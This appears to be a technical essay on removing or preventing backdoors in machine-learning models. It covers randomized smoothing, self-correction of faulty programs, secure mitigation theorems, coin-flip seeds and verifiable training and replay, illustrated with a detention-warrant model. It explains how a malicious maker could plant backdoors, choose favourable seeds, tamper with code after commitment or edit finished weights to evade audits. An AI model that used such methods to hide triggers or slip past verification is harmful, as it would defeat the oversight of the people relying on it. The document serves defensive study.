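The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues reverses ARC's assumptions in a way that suits the inspectorate better. The attacker chooses the input but does not control the natural distribution of inputs and correct answers. The defender returns a corrected answer instead of raising an alarm.

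## Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor makes certification impossible, because a certifier has to treat clean and backdoored models differently, but it doesn't rule out mitigation, which can treat every model the same way. A mitigator takes the purchased model and produces answers that the maker's hidden choices barely influence. It can't trust the model's answer to the given input, so it needs another source of information about the right answer. The known methods use the model's answers to other inputs, and each assumes something about how the answers to different inputs are related.

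### Averaging over noisy copies

In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to "immunize" a model while it is in use. It relies on randomized smoothing, which is also a defense against adversarial examples. The user makes many copies of an input *x*, adds random noise to each copy, runs the model *M* on all of them, and takes the most common answer. The noise added to each number in each copy is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

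Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give the guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. If a fraction *p* of all noisy copies receive the most common answer, the smoothed model gives that same answer on every input within a distance

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

of *x*. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. A mark that moves the input by less than 1.16 can't change the smoothed answer, whatever the maker has hidden in *M*.

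A larger σ protects against larger marks, but it also blurs differences between inputs that the model needs. At σ = 0 the smoothed model is *M*, and as σ grows without limit it gives every input the same answer. This trade-off is severe for the random-feature backdoor. Its key had length 20 in the example with 10,000 coordinates, so covering it at *p* = 0.99 would take a σ of about 8.6. But moving an input by a distance of only 1 leaves that network's features almost unrelated to their earlier values. With so much noise the answers would be close to coin tosses, so *p* would fall towards one half and *R* towards zero.

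A maker who knows σ can also plan for it. The simplest way is to plant a backdoor whose mark is longer than *R*. Another is to corrupt a whole region instead of a single point. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 coordinates, nearly all noisy copies of an order lie about 50 away from it. The company could pick one warrantless order and make the model allow everything within a distance of 51. The model would then allow almost every noisy copy, so the majority vote would be "allow". If no other real order lies that close, the model's measured accuracy would not change. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on mitigation, conclude that smoothing can work well against adversarial examples but does not defend effectively against a malicious maker. They add that an outsider can also defeat it by poisoning an honest maker's data.

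### Correcting a program that adds wrongly

Smoothing fails because it queries the model only near the suspicious input, where the maker can corrupt every answer. The 2024 paper instead spreads its queries across the full range of ordinary inputs, where the maker can't corrupt many answers without making the model visibly inaccurate. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on random self-reducibility, a property of problems whose answer on any input can be computed from the answers on random inputs.

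Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n*, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user draws a random number *u* and computes

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*),

using *P* for all three operations. With *n* = 100, the sum 38 + 47 and *u* = 71, the first call gives 109, which is 9 modulo 100. The second gives −24, which is 76. The third adds 9 and 76 to get 85, the right answer. If *P* is wrong about 38 + 47 itself, that no longer matters, because the user never asks for it directly unless *u* happens to be 0 or to reproduce the same pair.

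Each call fails with probability 15 per cent, so the corrected answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. This is worse than a single call to *P* on a random sum, but it is below one half, and the user can repeat the calculation with fresh values of *u* and take a majority vote. With 101 repetitions, the vote is wrong at most about 16 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 repetitions less than 0.1 per cent. (There is also a small chance, which vanishes as *n* grows, that the program's errors happen to cluster around this one sum.)

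The example assumes that the errors fall at random. A malicious programmer could instead make *P* wrong on every sum that begins with 38. This would affect only about 1 per cent of additions, but the first call would fail every time. A proper defence must make each query random on its own, whatever input the attacker chooses. This is possible for a program *f* that multiplies a number by a constant. The user computes *f*(*x* + *u*) − *f*(*u*), doing the subtraction without the program. *x* + *u* and *u* are each uniformly random, so no choice of *x* makes an error more likely.

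Alam and Saalmann describe an extension to polynomials, again with numbers modulo a prime. The user draws a random line through the input *x*\* and queries the model at points on the line other than *x*\*. Along the line, a polynomial of degree *d* becomes a polynomial in one variable, which *d* + 1 values determine. For degree 2, the answers at *t* = 1, 2 and 3 might be 6, 11 and 18. The only quadratic through them is *t*² + 2*t* + 3, so the answer at *x*\*, where *t* = 0, must be 3. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right with probability at least two thirds. The user can make an error less likely by repeating the procedure with new random lines and taking the most common result.

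### What counts as secure mitigation

The 2024 paper defines a backdoor very broadly. Many different models may be accurate enough to sell, and a backdoor is any malicious way of choosing among them. The defence is to replace the maker's choice with a standard one. Before looking at the purchased model, the defender fixes a distribution *G* of acceptable models, which may depend on the task but not on the maker. A mitigator is secure if, for every purchased model *f* with an error rate of at most ε₀, it satisfies two conditions:

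- the distribution of its output differs from *G* only negligibly;
- its output has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The removal method also has to be much cheaper than training a new model, since a buyer who can afford to train one can discard the purchased model.

The first condition means that a clean model and a backdoored one lead to essentially the same result. In Alam and Saalmann's formulation, a simulator with access to the task's data but not to the model could produce nearly the same answers. The condition covers every sufficiently accurate *f*, so it holds even against a maker with unlimited computing power and requires no hardness assumption. The methods below only query the model, so obfuscating its weights makes no difference.

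Paul Christiano and his co-authors required the defender in their backdoor game to recover the original function's answer. Secure mitigation requires less in this respect, because it doesn't promise that any given answer is correct. The models in *G* may still make mistakes, but nobody has chosen which ones. A company might still search for inputs on which these models go wrong, but it would have no secret advantage over anyone else who looked.

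The strength of the guarantee depends on how the defender measures difference. Total variation distance gives the strongest version. For models that output a number, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker version that requires only every answer to lie within a tolerance δ of the standard answer.

### Rules that depend on a few conditions

The paper's first theorem gives a global mitigator, which returns a whole new model. It applies to inputs that consist of *n* values, each +1 or −1, such as a form with yes/no boxes. A parity is the product of the values in any set of boxes, and every function of these inputs is a weighted sum of parities. A function is "τ-heavy" if each weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

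For example, a detention order might be valid only if a judge has signed it (*x*₁ = 1) and it names the detainee (*x*₂ = 1). With +1 for "allow" and −1 for "block", the rule is

*f*(*x*) = −½ + ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₁*x*₂.

All four weights have size ½, so the rule is ½-heavy, however many other boxes the form contains. The mitigator doesn't need to know which boxes matter. It works in three steps:

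1. It queries the purchased model using an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. This lists every parity with a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and none with a weight below τ/2, without checking all 2ⁿ sets of boxes.
2. It estimates the weight of each listed parity from correctly labelled examples.
3. It returns the weighted sum of these parities, or the sum's sign if the answer has to be yes or no.

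The maker can influence only the list in step 1, and the accuracy requirement prevents even that. If the purchased model and the ideal rule each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², every weight in the model is within τ/3 of the corresponding weight in the rule. In the example, the four parities in the rule have weights of at least 0.33 in the model, and all other parities have weights of at most 0.17. The list is therefore the same for every model that meets the error bound. The weights given to the parities on the list come from clean data, so a signature circuit or any other exception disappears.

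For yes/no models, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is 1 in 576 in the example, and the new model's error rate can be slightly over four times that. No yes/no function has a τ above 1, so the theorem never covers a model that is wrong more than 0.7 per cent of the time. The paper's own motivating example, a tax-screening model with 90 per cent accuracy, has an error rate far above this limit. The theorem also assumes that every combination of boxes is equally likely, which is never true of real forms.

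The mitigator saves the most work when a rule depends on about log *n* boxes. For *n* = 1,024 that is ten boxes, and the known way to learn such rules from random examples takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, or 10³⁰. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, and computer scientists conjecture that no method of learning these rules from random examples does. But τ can be as small as 1/512 for these rules, so the purchased model may need to be wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million. A buyer would need over 100 million labelled examples to check that.

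### Amounts that follow a formula

The other theorems give local mitigators for models that output a number. A local mitigator corrects the answer to one input at a time. In the linear case, the true answers have to be close to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For example, a fine might be a fixed charge plus an amount for each day of delay and an amount for each earlier offence. The inputs also have to be uniformly distributed over a bounded region that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

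The mitigator picks two random points on a line through the input *x*\*, queries the model at both, and uses the two answers to extrapolate linearly to *x*\*. If the model gives 70 at a distance of 8 and 75 at a distance of 10, the answer rises by 2.5 per unit, so the answer at *x*\* should be 50. The mitigator repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the estimates, which a few wildly wrong answers can't move far.

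Querying at *u* and *x*\* − *u*, as in the addition example, could give points outside the region. Picking points evenly along the line also fails. If *x*\* is at the centre of a ball, half of those points lie within half the radius. In 100 dimensions, that inner ball contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so a maker could corrupt all of it without affecting the model's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose the distance *r* with probability proportional to *r*ⁿ⁻¹, which makes each point uniformly distributed over the whole region.

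The number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes about *n*. But the method loses precision because both points usually lie near the edge of the region, far from *x*\* and close together, so small errors in the model's answers become large errors at *x*\*. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on at least 99 per cent of inputs. For *n* = 1,000 and a tolerance of €100, that is half a cent. The maker can still decide where the answer falls within the €100.

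A second version improves on both points if the noise in the true answers is harmless and independent of the input. It compares the model with some labelled examples to estimate any systematic error the maker has introduced, then subtracts it. The corrected answers are right on average for every input, so the maker can't lower the expected value of a particular person's fine, though they can make it less predictable. Errors grow by a factor of about *n*^0.9 instead of *n*, or about 500 instead of 1,000 for 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants.

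The polynomial version covers formulas that multiply inputs together, such as compensation equal to a daily rate times the number of days, which has degree 2. It queries *d* + 1 points on each line and fits a polynomial of degree *d*. The number of queries still doesn't depend on *n*, but errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)ᵈ. For 1,000 inputs and degree 2, that factor is 16 million, ignoring constants. The paper shows that in a closely related problem, errors must grow by at least *n* to a power proportional to *d*, so a better algorithm may not help much.

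### Why no method works for every task

A mitigator that worked for every possible task would have to work even when the correct answers have no pattern. Suppose a coin toss decided each input's correct label. Knowing the labels of a million inputs would then not help the mitigator predict the next one. Its only information about that label would be the model's own answer, which the model's maker controls.

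Goldwasser and colleagues compare mitigation with training from scratch. On the coin-toss task, anyone with a mitigator that uses *k* labelled examples and *q* queries could replace it with an ordinary learner that uses about 2(*k* + *q*) examples. They also apply a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that a learner that must succeed on every distribution gains essentially nothing from asking for the true labels of inputs it chooses, because it can simulate those queries with a large random sample. A mitigator has to work even when the purchased model is perfect, and querying a perfect model is the same as asking for true labels. A mitigator that worked for every distribution would therefore need at least as many resources as training a new model. This argument covers methods that only query the model, and they leave open whether reading the weights could help.

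Some tasks are far easier to learn with queries than from random examples. Cryptographers believe that learning a parity from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm does it efficiently when it can choose the inputs. For such a task, even an untrusted model is very useful to the buyer, who can query it on chosen inputs.

Mitigation therefore rests on assumptions about the true answers, which the company doesn't control. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with random labelled examples. The buyer can sometimes test the assumption about the true answers too. Tests exist for near-linear data, and for some tasks it may be possible to prove that a global mitigator's high accuracy on fresh data confirms the assumption. Otherwise the buyer has to rely on prior knowledge of the task, and if that knowledge is wrong, the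 guarantee doesn't hold.

### Detecting an input and correcting its answer

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares mitigation with detection for single inputs. A defender trains a model, and an attacker then sends it misleading inputs. The defender can either flag these inputs (detection) or answer them correctly anyway (mitigation). For classification, the two defences are equivalent, partly because each input has only one correct label. If a reliable correction procedure gives "block" where the model gives "allow", the model is wrong, so the defender can flag the input.

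In generative tasks, many answers may be valid, so a disagreement between two answers doesn't prove that either is wrong. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. A later version of the work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), presents the result as an advantage of computing after the input arrives. In one of its tasks, every valid answer continues a long step-by-step calculation, and encryption hides how far along the calculation each question is. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the calculation goes beyond anything the model's training could have covered. A defender who computes after seeing the question can continue the calculation from there. If training took 10¹² steps, about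 10⁶ more would be enough, ignoring smaller factors, while any fixed model of limited size trained on a similar budget would fail.

These results concern defenders who train their own models, and Gluch and colleagues point out that a maker who plants backdoors is a different problem. The argument about disagreements still applies to the detention model, which has only two possible answers. If the inspectorate had a reliable mitigator, it could run the mitigator alongside the purchased model and investigate every order on which the two differed. Those orders would include marked ones as well as some ordinary errors. This doesn't contradict undetectability, because the inspectorate would need a marked order to run through both.

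The constructed task is evidence that computing at the time of use can help in principle, but not that a given practical method does. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Francesco Croce and co-authors evaluated several such methods for image classifiers. None of the methods did better than a fixed model against attacks that took the defence into account, and all made the classifier slower to run.

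### Do legal judgments have this structure?

Fines, benefit payments and filing deadlines often follow a linear or polynomial formula. But a government that knows the formula can write it as ordinary code, so it doesn't need to buy or repair a model. Mitigation is useful in the narrower case where the right answers follow a simple pattern that nobody has written down.

Random self-reducibility seems harder to apply to deciding whether a document is a valid warrant. The inspectorate would have to turn one order into several random ones that each looked ordinary, and be able to work out the correct decision on the original from the correct decisions on those. There is no obvious way to add two detention orders as one adds numbers, and the validity of one person's warrant usually has no bearing on another's. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible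 in any meaningful sense.

A checklist of legal conditions comes closer. If clerks had already recorded findings such as whether a judge signed the order and whether it named the detainee, the correct decision might be a τ-heavy function of those findings. But the state would want a neural network for the harder step of extracting the findings from the documents. An exception hidden in that network would produce a false finding, which the mitigator would treat as correct.

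Legal rules also have rare but important exceptions. Suppose one order in 100,000 concerns someone with immunity from detention. A rule that ignores immunity is still right 99,999 times in 100,000, so the true answers are very close to it, and a mitigator could return that simpler rule. This would remove both the company's concealed exception and the lawful one. The theorems allow this because they assume only that the true answers are close to a simple function on average.

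To show that a body of law has the right structure, someone would first have to state the reduction, including how to generate the related cases and how to combine their answers. They could then test whether the combined answers match courts' decisions in past cases. The generated cases should also be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, since the model might behave differently on artificial cases. The test set would need many rare exceptions, and lawyers looking for counterexamples should choose some of the cases, because good results on a random sample would not show that the reduction works in the worst case, as mitigation requires.

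A weaker assumption about structure is easier to defend. The law often requires the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the detainee's name or the street in an address. The inspectorate could run the model on many copies of an order, replacing these details in each copy with ones drawn at random from ordinary orders, and take the majority answer. A trigger that depends on such a detail would rarely appear in the copies. This method applies self-reduction to only part of the input, so a trigger in the facts that matter would remain in every copy.

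### Rewriting inputs into a standard form

A simpler way to remove irrelevant details is to give each one a single permitted form. In the tax example by Goldwasser and colleagues, changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." can set off the backdoor. If the tax office converts every address to the same style before the model reads it, the trigger disappears. Rounding amounts to the nearest hundred also removes their last two digits, and replacing free text with checkboxes removes misspellings and unusual phrases, so the office doesn't need to know which detail carried the trigger.

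The secret list of favoured taxpayers still works after this rewriting, because standardizing the spelling of a name doesn't change whose name it is. The office could hide names from the model, but the same person may still be recognisable from an employer, a date of birth and an income. More generally, rewriting can't remove a trigger that consists of facts the model needs, such as an unusual combination of offence, date and place.

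Rewriting can still make the remaining triggers much easier to find. Suppose an officer can freely choose only the minute of the arrest on a standardized order. The inspectorate can then run the model on all 1,440 possibilities and see whether any changes the answer. A digital signature of several hundred bits would not fit in that field. But ten free choices of that size allow about 10³¹ combinations, too many to test and more than enough for a secret code. The benefit therefore depends on how much freedom remains across the whole form, and every field that the office fills in itself, such as a file number, reduces it.

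The program that does the rewriting also has to be trustworthy. Fixed rules for addresses and dates are short enough to inspect. Reducing a long legal document to its relevant facts would probably require a language model, and if the company supplied that model too, the company could hide the exception in it instead.

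## Controlling how the model was made

Mitigation works only for tasks whose correct answers follow a suitable pattern, and judging warrants may not be such a task. The inspectorate in the detention case might do better to demand evidence of how the model was made, because the certification lemma applies only to certifiers that judge a model by its weights.

Suppose the company must run an agreed program on agreed data, with random numbers *r* that it did not choose. If nothing else can affect the result, every weight follows from these three things:

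*W* = Train(code, data, *r*).

The inspectorate accepts only this *W*. Let δ be the highest probability with which a false *W* can pass its check. Then for any set *B* of models that the company has in mind before the draw of *r*,

Pr[the inspectorate accepts a model in *B*] ≤ Pr[a clean model is in *B*] + δ.

This holds because a model that passes is either the true output, which is clean by definition, or a false one, which passes with probability at most δ. *B* might be all the models that respond to a key the company has prepared. The inspectorate doesn't have to recognise these models, so the bound holds even if the backdoor is undetectable. But the bound doesn't protect against faults that the agreed procedure itself produces. If clean models often allow a certain warrantless order, the certified model may allow it too.

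### Fixed code and fixed data

The company can commit to a file by publishing its hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, and nobody knows an efficient way to find two files with the same fingerprint. Once the hash is public, the company can't swap the file undetected, because an inspector who receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The file can stay confidential until then.

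The code has to cover every step from the raw data to the file the police run, including any conversion or compression after training, because an attacker would insert the obfuscation backdoor at that stage. The code also has to be readable, since a hash identifies an obfuscated program without revealing what it does.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme that publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the run's settings, along with a public random seed. Proof that fine-tuning began from certain weights doesn't show how those weights were made, so a company that starts from a base model of unknown origin may still inherit a backdoor.

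The order of the data matters as well. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, warn that a trainer can steer the weights with specially made examples, or merely by rearranging genuine ones. The order should therefore come from the random seed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model from the company Gensyn that works this way. The seed and the lists of data files determine a single sequence of text, which stays the same however many machines train the model.

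### Random numbers the trainer did not choose

Fixing the code and data doesn't stop the random-feature backdoor, which enters through the random numbers. Publishing those numbers afterwards doesn't stop it either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays undetectable even when the client sees them, so the client needs to know how they arose. The 2022 paper lists three options:

- the verifier supplies the random numbers;
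- the trainer proves that it drew them correctly;
- a group of servers, at least one of them honest, generates them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol.

The first option is the simplest and would suit a bank that distrusts a seller. But whoever supplies the numbers could plant a backdoor in them. In the detention case, the inspectorate belongs to the same state as the police, so the people whose rights are at stake may not want it to choose the numbers alone.

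Choi and colleagues offer a form of the second option. Their trainer hashes each item in the dataset, then hashes the results together to get the seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one comma in one document gives an unrelated seed, so the trainer can't aim for a particular one, but it can still try many. To allow several experiments on the same dataset, the scheme lets the trainer add a 32-bit number of its own, which alone allows 4.3 billion seeds.

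How much this freedom helps the company depends on what it wants. To get the random-feature backdoor by luck in a network with 1,200 features, it would need every feature's inner product with its key to fall within 0.001 of a half-integer. For a given key, the probability is 0.002¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³²³⁹, so trying more seeds is pointless. A single exception is much easier to get. If one clean model in 100 wrongly allows a particular warrantless order, the company can train about 100 models with different seeds and submit one that allows it. Nobody could find signs of tampering in that model, because the company only chose which model to submit. A joint coin flip prevents this by producing one seed that the company has to use.

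### A coin flip among three rivals

Manuel Blum published the first coin-flipping protocol of this kind in 1981. In the detention case, the three parties could be the company, the inspectorate and a prisoners' rights association. The seed in this example is a number from 0 to 99 to keep the arithmetic short, but a real one would have at least 128 bits.

1. Each party secretly draws a random number and a long random string. It publishes a hash of its own name, the number and the string together.
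2. When all three hashes are public, each party reveals its number and string, and the others check them against the hash.
3. The seed is the sum of the three numbers modulo 100.

If the company drew 17, the inspectorate 62 and the association 45, the sum is 124 and the seed is 24.

The hash commits each party to its number without revealing the number. Without the random string, anyone could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched. The name stops a party from copying a rival's hash and later repeating whatever the rival reveals.

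One honest party is enough to make the seed random. Suppose the company and the inspectorate collude and choose numbers that add up to 79. They have to commit to their numbers before they know the association's, which is equally likely to be any of the 100. Each possible seed results from exactly one choice by the association (a seed of 24, for example, results only if it chose 45), so each has a probability of 1 in 100. The same argument works whichever party is honest. The three rivals therefore don't have to agree on whom to trust, because each can rely on its own number.

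### Why the seed has to come last

The protocol protects the training only if the company commits to the code and data before the coin flip. Suppose the company learns that the seed is 24 but wants training to start from 71. It could insert a line in the program that adds 47 to the seed. Programs contain many such constants, so this one would look no more suspicious than any other. If the company had to commit to the 47 before the coin flip, the sum would be as random as the seed.

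Choosing the data after the draw gives the company a similar opportunity, because once it knows the starting weights, it can calculate which examples would push them in a direction it likes. The defence by Choi and colleagues relies on the trainer not knowing the weights when it picks the data. The parties should therefore publish the hashes, allow time for objections, and only then flip the coin. If the company later has to change the code to fix a genuine bug, the parties need a new flip. They should count these corrections, because each one gives the company another draw.

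The program must also turn the seed into random numbers in a standard way. Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. An auditor can then recompute any number separately, on any hardware.

### When a party refuses to reveal

The last party to reveal its number can work out the seed before anyone else. It can't change the number, but it can refuse to reveal it. If the others then start again, the party gets another chance at a favourable seed. If each seed has a 1 per cent chance of being favourable, one refusal raises the party's chance to 1.99 per cent, and ten refusals raise it to about 10.5 per cent. If the others go ahead without the missing number, the party can still choose between two seeds, and two colluding parties can choose among up to four.

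If the company refuses, the inspectorate could treat it as having withdrawn from the contract. This wouldn't deter the association, which might be glad to block the system. Alternatively, after publishing the hashes, each party could split its number into shares so that any two parties can reconstruct it. If one party then refused, the other two could recover its number, but this fails if two parties collude and both refuse.

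A short deadline removes most of the benefit of refusing, because the company usually can't tell whether a seed is favourable until it has trained a model with it. If training takes a week and the parties have to reveal within an hour, the company has to decide whether to refuse without knowing what it would gain.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

With code, data and seed fixed, the inspectorate still has to check that the company ran the program and submitted the result. It could repeat the whole calculation, but some calculations are much easier to check than to carry out. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes about a billion multiplications by the standard method. To check that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a verifier can draw a random list *v* of 0s and 1s and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong,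 each test has at least a one-half chance of detecting the error, so 40 tests leave less than one chance in a trillion of missing it.

Cryptographic proofs of training extend this idea to a whole training run. The trainer produces a proof that the verifier can check quickly, and a false claim passes with negligible probability. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer keep the data secret and publish only a commitment to it, but doesn't hide the training procedure. That suits a public certifier, which wants an open procedure. Keeping the data secret is more of a problem, because a proof about a dataset that nobody else has read can't show whether it contains poisoned documents.

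The main obstacle is computing time. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and co-authors published a proof system for neural networks and tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the system took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 pictures, with a simplified network of 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes. Even at the lower figure, one pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 would take more than a month. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a faster system that needs less than a second per update for 10 million weights, but still considers such methods usually too slow to be practical.

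Liang and colleagues prove the finished model's performance rather than how it was trained, which avoids the computation of proving the training. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge how well the committed model does on them. Because the trainer commits before seeing the texts, it cannot tailor the model to them. For the operations the team measured, the proof took between 41 and 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training had lasted. But the proof covers only the model's behaviour, so the certification lemma applies again, and an undetectable backdoor would pass.

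Rounding causes a further difficulty, because training uses numbers of limited precision and each operation rounds its result. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing proof systems for such data verify a rounded version of the calculation and do not directly verify the exact output. They construct a proof system whose verifier accepts any result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one and rejects, with high probability, any result further away than a larger distance Δ. The verifier's work grows polynomially with the number of layers in the calculation. This is a drawback for training, which has many layers because each of many thousands of updates builds on the last.

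A tolerance is reasonable in most numerical work, but here it gives the company some freedom to choose the weights. Choi and colleagues note that small changes to a model's weights could be enough to insert a backdoor. An inspectorate would do better to fix the rounding in advance, require a proof of exactly that calculation, and deploy the resulting weights.

### Training transcripts

A training transcript contains a run's data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier retrains the model between selected checkpoints and compares the results. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that trainers would probably not want to reveal all this. Choi and colleagues assume that the trainer trusts the verifier to keep the transcript secret.

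They also add a test that needs no retraining. A language model's error is temporarily lower on text it has just been trained on than on comparable text it has not been trained on. If the trainer used a batch of data between two checkpoints, this difference should jump at the second one. Checking 1 per cent of the data in this way takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the test detected transcripts in which two runs had been spliced together, intermediate checkpoints had been invented or data had been left out. The temporary drop in error also appeared in models with up to a billion weights.

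The test works much less well against added data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to check. Retraining the right segment would reveal the addition, but in the GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments, a verifier who retrained two at random would miss a single altered one 89 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted with a little extra data or with small changes to the weights. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in their experiments with 250 documents, so transcripts of this kind are better evidence against a large undisclosed dataset than against a backdoor.

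### Repeating the run exactly

Honest repetitions of a training run usually don't give identical weights, so a small discrepancy is not conclusive. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders, and the resulting differences grow over thousands of training steps.

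Srivastava and colleagues solve this by calculating with extra precision and rounding after each layer, so that two processors nearly always round to the same value. They can still round differently when a result lies almost exactly between two values, so the trainer records which way it rounded in close cases and the auditor copies those choices. With this log, three types of GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and a fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

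If training can be repeated exactly, disputes about it are easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor each store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree and search for the first point where they differ, halving the range each time. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes 17 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed part of the training. One honest auditor is enough to expose a trainer whose weights differ from those of the agreed run.

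A weakness of the rounding log is that it consists of the trainer's own choices. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a trainer who knows the auditor's hardware could pick from 2ⁿ possible models if *n* results lie close to a rounding boundary. They consider *n* small because the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50, but over that run's roughly 78,000 steps this adds up to nearly two million. They argue that a trainer couldn't use this freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, and they leave a full analysis to future work. Coarser rounding removed the need for corrections in both tasks, with little effect on accuracy, so an inspectorate could require it and refuse to accept a log.

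Gensyn's Open-1B needs no log, because its software performs every sum in the same fixed order on every type of hardware. The model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 48 GPUs for 27.8 days. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so that anyone can replay a step on other hardware and expect a bit-for-bit identical result. This method made training take about five times as long as with optimised standard software. Donaghy and colleagues report that the model trails on benchmarks because the slower training limited how much text it could learn from.

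At the measured speeds, the run processed about 400 billion tokens in some 86,000 steps. Replaying one step on a single GPU of the same type would take about 15 minutes, and all of them about two and a half years. Gensyn therefore proposes that many independent auditors share the work. An inspectorate could also rent a similar cluster and repeat the whole run in about a month. Choi and colleagues rule out full repetition for a government that audits every AI developer, but a state might find it affordable for a single model used to decide who goes to prison. However, the library that makes exact repetition possible is proprietary, so auditors who use it depend on software from the company whose model they are checking.

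### Checking a sample of the steps

Liu and Sharma reduce the computation needed by replaying only some steps. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights, the data and the optimiser's internal numbers before and after each update, then replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, this added at most 19 per cent to the training time and 11 per cent to the memory. They measured these overheads over 100 million tokens, far less than a full run, and used a model with 100 million weights to test whether the system detects tampered weights.

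If the trainer falsifies *k* steps, replaying 1 per cent of them catches at least one with probability

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of detection is 95 per cent for 300 false steps and 63 per cent for 100, but only 1 per cent for a single one. The method therefore works well against undeclared data spread over many updates, which is what the experiments tested. A company that edited the weights only once could disguise the edit as an ordinary update and would probably escape detection. Someone would have to replay every step to rule that out.

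The fast version also relies on an obfuscated checking program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter this program, and call this an engineering assumption. Their security proof instead assumes a cryptographic method of attestation.

| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | Main weakness against backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of each step (Abbaszadeh and co-authors) | About 10 million weights | 15 or 22 minutes per step | Too slow for large models |
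| Transcript (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion, memory effect only | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | Misses small additions and edits |
| Replay with a rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times, auditor 1.3–1.7 times | Trainer can influence the log |
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | Training about 5 times as slow | Covers only the steps that someone replays |
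| Sampled replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | Up to 1.19 times | A single false step usually escapes |

For the detention model, exact replay of every step gives the strongest evidence at a size that is currently practical.

### Custody of the finished weights

Verifying a training run achieves little if someone can change the weights afterwards. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that very small edits to a finished model's weights can plant a backdoor without retraining, while the model still behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. An honest company's model is therefore at risk too, although Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a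 real attack.

These edits are not undetectable in the cryptographic sense. AI agents that Microsoft asked to examine the weights could find anomalies. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at the company, warned that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals.

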